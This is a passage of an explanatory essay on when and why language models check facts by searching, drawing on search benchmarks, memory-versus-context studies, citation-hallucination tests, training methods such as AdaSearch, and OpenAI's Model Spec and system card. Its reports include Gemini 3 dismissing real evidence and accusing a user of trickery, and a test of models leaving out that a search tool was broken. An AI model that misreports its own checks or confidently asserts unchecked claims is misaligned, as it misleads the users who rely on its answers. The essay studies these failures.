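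It is more reasonable to ask models to search on the kinds of question where searching usually helps. Some products already do this well when such questions are easy to recognize. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* used 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about well-known facts. GPT-5 mini answered 37 percent of the news questions correctly without its search tool and 83 percent with it. It answered 99 percent of the questions about well-known facts correctly without searching, so a search could hardly help. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on at least 90 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the others.

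Part of this success came from the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the other questions did. The study scored each product by taking the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, then subtracting the share on which it ignored its lack of knowledge, usually by not searching. The two products scored about 0.84 on news questions with these time clues and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without.

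Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it abstained instead of searching, even though it evidently had some sign that it lacked the answer. Getting better at detecting gaps in its knowledge would therefore not have fixed its failure to search on those 90 questions.

Leading models can make the same mistake. In *BlindToChange* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped the search on more than half of the test items about people who had died, while the open models skipped it on at most 30 percent. When Gemini did search, it was right 80.5 percent of the time. Whether GPT-5.4 searched depended heavily on its effort setting, which the developer controls. At high effort, it searched on 97.5 percent of these items and was the most accurate model.

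It is fair to blame a model or its developer for failures like these, because they can be avoided without predicting how much a search would help on each question. Searches use few resources, so a sensible default is for the model to search unless the fact is both well known and unlikely to have changed, and for the developer to tell it that it may still decline to answer afterwards. This would waste many searches on questions like C, but nobody has yet shown how to identify those questions in advance.

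## Do models follow the evidence they find?

A search can correct a model's wrong memory only if the results contradict it and the model then changes its answer. Suppose a model wrongly remembers that Harry Shearer is British. A search for his name will probably return a page that corrects the mistake, but a search for British comedians who moved to Los Angeles may return pages that never mention him, which would give the model no reason to change its answer. Even with the right page in its context, the model may still answer that he is British.

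### Queries that start from a guess

*LiveBrowseComp* examined where search agents, models that search many times while working on one question, get their queries. It used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and labels showing which ones support each answer. It classified each query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, or retrieval-originated if that information first appeared in the search results. For example, an agent trying to identify a college makes a model-originated query if it searches for a name it came up with itself, and a retrieval-originated query if it takes the name from a page it has just read.

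More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60 percent in the later rounds of searching. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* concludes that agents mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. But testing a guess is a normal way to do research. The origin of a query doesn't show whether the results could prove the guess wrong, or whether the agent would abandon the guess if they did.

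The researchers also found that agents often did not use a document that supported the right answer after a search returned it. They counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, GLM-5.1 used 24.7 percent of these documents and DeepSeek v3.2 used 32.2 percent, with the other two models in between. Some of this neglect may be harmless, since a document may support a point the agent has already settled, and an agent that returns to a document after four rounds counts as having ignored it.

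The researchers wrote 335 new questions to see how agents search when they can't guess. Each question depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, no model answered more than 2 percent of them correctly. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. Human searchers found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31 percent of the new questions and 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions.

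This is good evidence that memory contributes a lot to agents' scores on older questions, but weaker evidence that they search badly, since anyone searches better with a good first guess. Eight of the 11 agents also scored above 31 percent on the new questions, so even without help from memory, most did at least as well as people who had to try for two hours before they could give up.

### When the search finds nothing

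In another test, the researchers removed from the search index every document that supported a right answer, leaving only irrelevant documents and ones that looked relevant but didn't help. All six agents could still search, but they scored lower than they had closed-book. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent, Kimi-K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3 percent, and the average from 26.1 to 6.2 percent. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure, because a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it.

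Losing confidence in that answer may be reasonable, however. Let *p* be the agent's confidence in a remembered answer before it searches. Let *s* be the chance that the search finds support for the answer if it is right, and *f* the chance that it finds apparent support if the answer is wrong. If the search finds no support, the agent's confidence should become:

P(right | no support) = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

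Suppose that *p* is 60 percent and *f* is 10 percent. If a search would find support for a right answer 90 percent of the time, an empty search should lower the agent's confidence to 14 percent. If a search would find support only 20 percent of the time, confidence should fall only to 57 percent. BrowseComp's answers are hard to find, so one failed search is weak evidence against an answer, though repeated failures strengthen it. The agents had no way to know that somebody had emptied the index.

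But doubt about one answer doesn't make any other answer better. At 14 percent, the remembered answer may still be more likely than any other single candidate. If so, an agent that has to answer should give it, and one that may abstain could abstain. Reasonable updating can therefore explain abstaining or hedging, but not switching to a less likely answer.

The scores count both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, so they don't separate the two. The closed-book instructions were to make a best guess when uncertain, while the search instructions were to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. That difference probably accounts for some of the fall. But agents that ran out of steps or space were told to answer, and Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found that searching tends to make models abstain less, so many of the lost correct answers may have become wrong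 answers rather than abstentions.

The scoring also exaggerates how much the models knew to begin with. Each model had four tries at every question and needed only one right answer, which rewards varied guessing. MiniMax's closed-book score of 44.5 percent could mean that as few as 11 percent of its individual answers were right. Even so, its accuracy must have fallen when the documents were removed, because at most 8 percent of its answers can have been right in that test.

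Some agents respond sensibly to poor search results. *DeepStress* (2026) lowered the quality of the documents that a search returned. Agents built on GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at high effort settings. Most of the open models designed for searching made few searches and hardly changed their behavior.

### When memory and a page disagree

A search may also return a page that contradicts what the model remembers. To study such conflicts, researchers usually ask the model a question without documents to find out what it remembers, then ask again with documents. *ReCon* (2026) uses this method to create two settings. If the remembered answer is right, the model gets false documents and should keep its answer. If the remembered answer is wrong, the model gets one document with the truth and up to three false ones, and should change its answer. The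 model isn't told which setting it is in, so it has to judge whether its memory or the page is more reliable.

Experiments have produced very different results on whether models follow a document or their memory when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known examples. In a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their remembered answer 47 percent of the time. In a 2024 experiment by Jian Xie and colleagues, they followed the document 96 percent of the time. Longpre's group made false documents by swapping one name for another in a real passage, which can leave the rest of the passage inconsistent with the new name. Xie's group used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to this difference in evidence quality, although the models were also three years apart.

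Models also seem to rely less on memory when they are given more text. Chen and colleagues (2022) gave models 50 to 100 passages, and the models gave memorized answers less than 3.6 percent of the time.

Convincing falsehoods could still mislead GPT-5.2, a leading model from late 2025. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that Sun and colleagues found the model was right 89.2 percent of the time on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7 percent when the prompt contained highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A model that searches the web could similarly get a fact wrong that it had remembered correctly if it opened a well-written page with a mistake in it.

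Models are more likely to stick to a remembered answer, rather than follow a supplied text, when the fact changes over time or is disputed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measured how far a supplied text shifted a model's answer. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than how well known it was. Some resistance to a single page is sensible when a fact is disputed, but it is close to the opposite of what a user needs when the fact changes over time, because those memories are the most likely to be out of date.

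Developers can't easily fix this by adjusting a few parts of the model. Earlier research found that some attention heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work by Li and colleagues showing that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Weakening a "memory head" may therefore help on one question but have no effect or do harm on another.

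### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before Google released it, and mentioned the date. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the model insisted it was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that the model dismissed these as fakes until he discovered that its search tool was off and turned it on. Gemini then accepted the date and said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

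According to these reports, the error arose because the model's training data ended in 2024. But a cutoff in 2024 is evidence that the year is no longer 2024, because a company takes months to finish and test a model after collecting its data, and people then use the model for a year or more. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED asked about Venezuela in January 2026, for example, had training data that ended 16 months earlier. Gemini could have inferred from its cutoff alone that the year was probably 2025 or later. To learn the exact year and month, it needed information from the user, the surrounding software or a search.

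Gemini's distrust of the screenshots is easier to defend, because anyone can fake a screenshot and Gemini had no independent way to check these. Suppose such screenshots are 20 times as likely to appear if the date in them is real as if it is not. After seeing them, a model that started out 1 percent confident that the year is 2025 should be about 17 percent confident, and may still reasonably suspect a trick. A model that started out 95 percent confident should be almost certain. So Gemini's main mistake was probably its starting assumption, which made good evidence look like a hoax. It also makes sense that Gemini accepted the search tool's results after doubting the screenshots, since a user can't easily tamper with those results.

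This was one conversation, made public because it was funny, so it doesn't show how often models reject the date. A similar mistake occurred at the small firm Workloft in August 2026. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes how an AI news filter picked out an Anthropic announcement about a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. A later review concluded that the story was probably invented, partly because of an odd detail about a quantum computer's laser. Opening the page showed that the announcement was real. Churchill argues that when a story looks made up to a language model, this is evidence of the limits of the model's knowledge and little evidence of whether the story is true.

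### Citations that don't support the claim

A model can also accept a source and then cite it for claims the source doesn't contain. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *HalluHard*, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model wrote two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model being tested had to cite sources for its factual claims.

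An automated judge then took claims from the answers, fetched the cited sources, and checked whether each source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions, and counted the whole response as a hallucination if it found any. To limit the cost, the researchers ran 100 of the opening questions in each field except programming, where they ran all 200.

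The table shows the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that they tested both with and without web search:

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
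| GPT-5.2 with thinking | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Fan and colleagues present their results as evidence against the common belief that web search can solve hallucination. Others can point out that search halved Claude's hallucination rate, and that GPT-5 with thinking and search answers 95.1 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Both are right, but about different tasks. A search can often settle SimpleQA's questions, which each ask for one short fact, whereas *HalluHard* asks for long, detailed answers, in which a model can find a good source and still get its contents wrong.

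Search improved the average for both models, but two of the eight individual results were slightly worse with search, Claude's in programming by 3.3 points and GPT-5.2's in law by 2.1 points. These differences are small enough to be chance, so they are no reason to think that search increases errors in those fields, though they do suggest that it didn't help much there.

The improvement came mostly from better references. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but its sources still failed to support 51.6 percent of its claims, down from 73.8 percent. For Claude, unsupported content fell much further, from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. Fan and colleagues think the models' choice of sources explains this difference. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude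 cited more encyclopedias. If they are right, GPT-5.2 was often describing details of papers it couldn't read. The lack of access was the tool's fault, but the model could have limited its claims to what it had seen.

None of these figures measures the share of statements that are false, because a true statement with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination. A model without search has to write its citations from memory, so some of the benefit of search comes from better citations rather than more accurate statements. The judge is also imperfect. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human reviewers 87.9 percent of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

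Errors also carry over within a conversation, because a model's earlier answers become part of its context. A model that follows its context faithfully will also follow its own mistakes unless something leads it to check them. Depending on the model and field, 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later.

### Wrong pages and wrong readings

A chatbot with search can give a wrong answer because it relied on the wrong page or misread the right one. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they gave six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots used their makers' own search tools.

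Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent, GPT-5 85.0 percent and the much older GPT-4o mini 69.0 percent. In a one-day comparison, removing the multiple-choice options lowered average accuracy from about 87 to about 70 percent. With search off, the models still got 51 to 61 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. The questions came from that day's news, so the models could often pick the most likely option without having read about the event.

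Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause of the error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no relevant or sufficient material | 581 | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The answer was in the wrong format to score | 137 | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
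| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 67 | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| The model confused the time or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The top two rows, which are retrieval errors, make up 71.5 percent of the total. The last five rows, counted together as failures to use evidence correctly, add up to 289 errors, or about 2 percent of all 12,600 answers. Even if the classification is rough, this rate is much lower than the *HalluHard* results would suggest. The tasks explain much of the difference, because choosing one detail from five options leaves far less room for unsupported claims than writing several paragraphs.

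The classification is rough. All three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5 percent of the errors. The "retrieval" category also includes some of the model's own decisions, since the model often writes the query and chooses which results to rely on. A model that searches only for its own guess could therefore cause an error listed in the table as a retrieval error.

Many errors in the second row came from models that followed their evidence. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but models answered from English-language shipping reports that gave 10 to 12 percent. They mistakenly treated a source on the same subject as if it answered the same question. Suzgun and colleagues don't count this as hallucination in the usual sense, because the models reported what was in their sources.

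Such substitutions were especially common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Some chatbots may also have been unable to open the original articles. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, and Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited it.

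The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some questions, such as a name or a date, as a user who misremembered the news might, and added an option for "insufficient information to answer" (*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*). Accuracy fell to 70 percent for Grok 4 and 19 percent for GPT-5, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. The most accurate chatbot noticed only 59 percent of the false details, while the second most accurate noticed 80 percent, the highest share of any chatbot. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the top chatbot's lead to stronger retrieval.

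## Why do trained models answer instead of checking, and can training change it?

Developers train a chatbot in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it using example conversations, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks that a program can grade. Both phases can favor answering over admitting ignorance, but post-training with a search tool can produce a model that searches far too much.

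### Learning from finished text

During pretraining, a model's score depends only on the probability it gives to each next token. The text it learns from rarely shows a writer looking something up. The editor who wrote that Harry Shearer is American may have checked several sources, but the article contains only the result. Writers also rarely say that they don't know something, and Xie, Gopinath and colleagues suggest this is because people mostly write down what they know. A model trained to continue such text will supply a date after "was born on", whether or not it has any basis for one.

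Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some of these errors are unavoidable. Their proof compares writing true statements with a task that seems easier, judging whether a statement is true. Suppose someone gives a pretrained model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and counts the model as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. Then:

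Share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of the mixture misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

If a person never appears in the training data, and the model spreads its probability for their birthday evenly over 365 dates, no date passes the cutoff. The model then rejects every statement, including the true ones, so it misjudges half the mixture. Doubling that error rate gives one, and the second term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Nearly every date the model writes must therefore be wrong.

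The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing how often statements above the cutoff occur in the training text with how often the model produces them. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because the training text contains dates and the model would never produce them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

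Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) was an earlier version of this argument. It leads to a rough forecast. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reason isn't that the model forgets what it has read once. Facts that appear only once are a sign of how many similar facts don't appear at all. (The method of estimating this comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free evidence, published it in 1953.)

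This explains invented birthdays better than it explains the Shearer biography. Shearer's nationality appears on many pages, and Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored nearly all the prominent facts the study tested. A separate part of the proof covers models that fit learnable facts badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word while thinking, correctly counted one. Recall failures that thinking can fix seem to be of this kind.

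The proof also applies only to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates. It would answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could therefore remove these errors in principle.

### Why guessing scores well

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist because tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests. As an invented example, suppose a model can recall the answers to 60 of 100 questions. It has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly, and a search would find the answers to 32 of them.

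| What the model does about the other 40 | Right | Wrong | Score if errors lose nothing | Score if errors lose 1 | Score if errors lose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Searches, and abstains if that fails | 92 | 0 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Searches, and guesses if that fails | 94 | 6 | 94 | 88 | 76 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate that reply below one that contains errors.

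Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a confidence target of 50 percent and 9 points for a target of 90 percent. (For 75 percent the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The earlier worked example used the same rule for choosing between answering and abstaining, with *k* as the penalty for a wrong answer. They want the most influential existing tests to adopt this rule, because they doubt that a few extra tests of hallucination can outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

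They add that search doesn't remove the incentive, since a model whose search fails still scores better by guessing. But the table also shows that searching scores higher than guessing even when errors lose no points. Right-or-wrong grading therefore explains why models guess when they have no tool or their search fails, but not why they skip a search they could have made. That must have another cause, such as post-training without a tool, a penalty for searching or settings that favor speed.

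Another weakness is that the argument shows only which behavior would score best, without showing that the tests produced it. Kalai and colleagues didn't train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see whether the rules changed how often they guessed. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers, but Claude Fable 5's gain on it came mainly from higher accuracy. One would expect that if a single test can't change the incentive, but also if the incentive mattered little.

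A confidence target also works only if the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. In Kale's test, GPT-5.4's confidence did this only slightly better than chance on trivia questions. Such a model can meet a strict target only by abstaining on many questions it would have answered correctly.

### Do people's ratings favor confidence?

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare replies, and the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which they will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that this process "rewards confident responses regardless of correctness". If so, a model could raise its reward more by dropping "I think" from a doubtful answer than by checking it.

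The evidence for this claim is limited. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the results. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on human preferences from that of the rest of post-training, and choosing among four options is different from deciding how to word a reply. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on preferences reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

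OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* provide more direct evidence that users dislike hedging. In March 2026, the company responded to feedback by updating GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI also describes the updated model as more accurate, and removing a needless caveat is an improvement. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell a needless caveat from a necessary one, so users will complain about both.

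### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to use a search tool. The simplest reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, however the model reached it. Because this reward doesn't penalize searching, it never favors skipping a search that might help even slightly.

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a seven-billion-weight model that had been trained this way with a method called Search-R1. The model searched on every question, including the 27.6 percent it could have answered from memory.

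The same reward can fail to teach a model to search, because a correct guess earns as much as an answer based on evidence the model found. In Bronder's trial of the automatic checking program, 11 of Qwen's 21 unsupported claims happened to be true, and a reward based only on the answer would have reinforced all 11. A model that rarely searches at the start of training may also use the tool too few times to learn that searching earns more reward.

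An obvious fix is to penalize each search. Lin and colleagues tried a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per search for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained models searched too little. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 33.2 percent, compared with 38.1 percent with Search-R1.

The search penalty is too small to explain this. Even if every answer had taken the maximum of three searches, Search-R1's accuracy would have earned an average reward of 0.32 under the new rule, compared with 0.23 for a model trained without search, which got 23.1 percent right. The best policy under this reward would therefore still search often. Lin and colleagues blame the learning process. The model has to learn both how to answer and when to search from a single reward, and it can learn that fewer searches earn more without learning which searches to drop.

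### Separating the decision from the answer

*AdaSearch* teaches the two skills in separate stages:

1. The model practices each question both from memory only and with the search tool. In both cases it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. The researchers sample several answers from memory to each training question. If at least half are right, they label the question as one that memory can handle. The model then reasons about whether it can answer from memory, gives a yes or a no, and earns 1 if this matches the label.

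In use, the model makes the yes-or-no judgment first. It then receives instructions either to answer from memory or to search.

The table compares this method with the others on Qwen2.5-3B, with results averaged over seven sets of questions. "Decision Shaping" adds 0.5 to the reward when the model searches on a question it could rarely answer before training, or doesn't search on one it usually could. IKEA, an earlier method, penalizes searches when the answer is right and rewards having searched when it is wrong.

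| Method | Right answers (%) | Share of skipped searches where memory was enough (%) | Share of questions memory could answer on which the model skipped the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | – | 0 |
| Charge for each search | 33.2 | 36.1 | 76.8 |
| Decision Shaping | 34.1 | 42.0 | 70.3 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 45.0 | 53.4 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 |

AdaSearch led to 34 to 38 percent fewer searches than Search-R1. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on Qwen and 1.7 on a Llama model of similar size, a smaller drop than with any of the methods that penalized or rewarded searching.

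The models still judge poorly when to rely on memory. When the Qwen model chose to do so, memory was enough only 45 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for Llama. The scoring requires an exact match with a reference answer, so it must count some right answers as wrong, but even allowing for that, the models often misjudge what they know. Accuracy fell so little apparently because a search would not have produced a right answer to most of the questions that the models wrongly tried to answer from memory.

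Lin and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score, F1, which is high only if both are high. AdaSearch scores 54.0 on Qwen. The paper reports 23.1 for the model that never searches, but the paper's formula gives about 36, so AdaSearch's improvement over never searching is smaller than it appears.

The labels also record only whether memory is enough, not whether a search would do better, so the model learns to search for answers that no page contains. In this, AdaSearch resembles the classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained on hidden states, which could predict whether a search was needed but not whether it would help. The researchers could have estimated how much searching helped on each training question by comparing the two kinds of practice attempt from the first stage, but they made the labels using only the attempts from memory. Lin and colleagues describe another method,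 DeepRAG, which decides at each step of a problem whether to retrieve. Its training data comes from exploring different sequences of decisions, which is closer to learning from the difference a search makes.

### How far the training transfers

AdaSearch's skill carried over to some new questions. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, the Llama version matched Search-R1's accuracy of 42.4 percent while skipping many searches. On MuSiQue, which is harder, it scored 13.2 percent to Search-R1's 14.6. On 2WikiMultihopQA, both versions of AdaSearch were more accurate than Search-R1, so searching every time doesn't always give the best accuracy.

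Lin and colleagues think that reasoning before the decision helps with unfamiliar questions. They tested this with a version trained only to reproduce the labels. That version made worse decisions overall, especially on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Its accuracy was higher on Qwen (37.0 percent, compared with 36.0) but lower on Llama (36.6 percent, compared with 39.0).

All of these tests ask for short answers, use a search tool that looks through a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and have reference answers that don't change. A model therefore gets no reward for recognizing that a finance minister may have left office since its training data ended, which is the kind of judgment Kale's questions about changed facts required. The largest model tested had seven billion weights, so it is also unclear how much a leading model would benefit.

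### Rewards for honest doubt

A reward can also depend on how confident the model says it is. One way is to subtract the Brier score from the reward for a right answer. If the model states a confidence of *q*, its reward is:

1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one

Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.64 if it claims 80 percent, 0.60 if it claims certainty and 0.55 if it claims 50 percent. Stating its true chance of being right always gives the highest average reward. That reward also rises as answers become more accurate, so the model gains nothing by giving bad answers and admitting they are bad.

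Unlike a penalty for wrong answers, this reward doesn't make the model give up any right answers. But someone still has to decide what to do at each level of confidence. If a developer has the model abstain below some cutoff, it will withhold some right answers, and the number depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. What the model learns may also carry over poorly to new subjects, as happened when Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew an answer.

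Some older methods teach models to abstain by training them on examples. Lin and colleagues mention R-Tuning, which trains models to refuse questions they can't answer, and SaySelf, which starts from self-assessments written by GPT-4 and then uses reinforcement learning to calibrate the model's confidence. Models trained with either method can warn users when to be careful. But to give fewer wrong answers without losing right ones, a system has to search when it is unsure. Mistral Small, for example, often abstained on news questions when it could have searched.

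Simple instructions can partly solve this problem, as Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found when they told models that abstaining was allowed. Developers have little reason to retrain a model before trying this.

### What OpenAI asks its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

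1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This standard is sounder than right-or-wrong grading because it ranks abstaining above being wrong. But the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should abstain. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −3. A model should then abstain if its chance of being right is below about 42 percent, hedge if that chance is between 42 and 89 percent, and answer confidently above that. Other values in the same order would give different cutoffs. OpenAI leaves the decision to judgment, asking for more caution when the model is less certain or a mistake would do more harm.

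The examples are more specific about checking. Asked for the population of Paraguay, a model should search the web. OpenAI counts reciting the figure from the 2022 census as a violation, because it is probably out of date. Asked for the MD5 hash of "hello", a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the word, a model may answer from memory, since this hash appears all over the web. For "gremlin", whose hash it is unlikely to have memorized, it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. The same formula produces both hashes, so the examples require the model to know which particular answers it can recall. Moran and Whiting found little evidence of this ability in models' reports about themselves.

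These rules are guidelines, the level of instruction that developers and users can override most easily. OpenAI's release notes describe a later update to the document, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document partly a "target" and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The same day, it published tests that measure how well its models follow the document, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

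Anthropic's guide for developers makes a similar distinction between when to search and when to answer from memory. Google's stated rule for AI Overviews is about the evidence behind a summary rather than the model's memory.

### What the measurements cover

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and behavior report published with the model, includes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI ran new models on these conversations and measured how often they made any error and how often they repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

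OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations were chosen for their errors. This choice may also exaggerate the advantage of the newer model, Astra. The reports came from users of earlier models, and if those models included Sol, the test includes questions selected because Sol got them wrong.

Another test gives the model a task that normally requires a search, but breaks the search tool and measures how often the model's final message doesn't mention that the tool was broken. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. The test is useful for measuring honesty about a check that didn't happen, but neither it nor the test based on users' reports measures whether a model uses a working tool when it should.

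The published numbers can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave its hallucination rate as 4.2 percent and Sol's as 12.2 percent. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the page later gave 2 and 9.4 percent before returning to the original figures. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the way it is run. That explanation is reasonable, but a few points is as large as Astra's whole rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

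### Who pays for the check

According to a note on the launch page, the scores are the highest a model achieved at any level of effort. Users often get less effort than that. OpenAI reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on January 10, 2026, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses, and made another small cut on February 3. The company says such changes are meant to find the best balance between quality and speed. The level of effort can affect checking as well as reasoning. In *BlindToChange*, for example, GPT-5.4 searched far more often at high effort.

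The decision to search is therefore partly commercial. A search that costs about a cent is often worth making if the person who pays for it also benefits from the better answer. But on a free or flat-rate plan, the company pays for the search, while the user suffers most of the harm from a wrong answer. The company may lose customers if its answers are often wrong, but it hears about errors only when somebody notices them, whereas it hears about slow answers immediately.

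Developers can make the same trade-off at several points. They may penalize searches during training, shorten the default thinking time, or use a routing system that decides, before the model receives a question, whether to run a live search. Each choice can be sensible, since many searches are useless. But each may also prevent a search that would have corrected the model's answer, even if the model can recognize when it is uncertain and use a source well.

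## Does failing to check show that a model is irrational or does not know?

For Marcus, the wrong nationality in the Shearer biography is a symptom of something worse. He writes that language models have "such a superficial understanding of their own output" that they can't begin to check it, and that they don't know who Harry Shearer is. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The facts were easy to check.
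2. The system didn't check them.
3. A system that understood what it was saying would have checked them.
4. So the system doesn't understand what it is saying.

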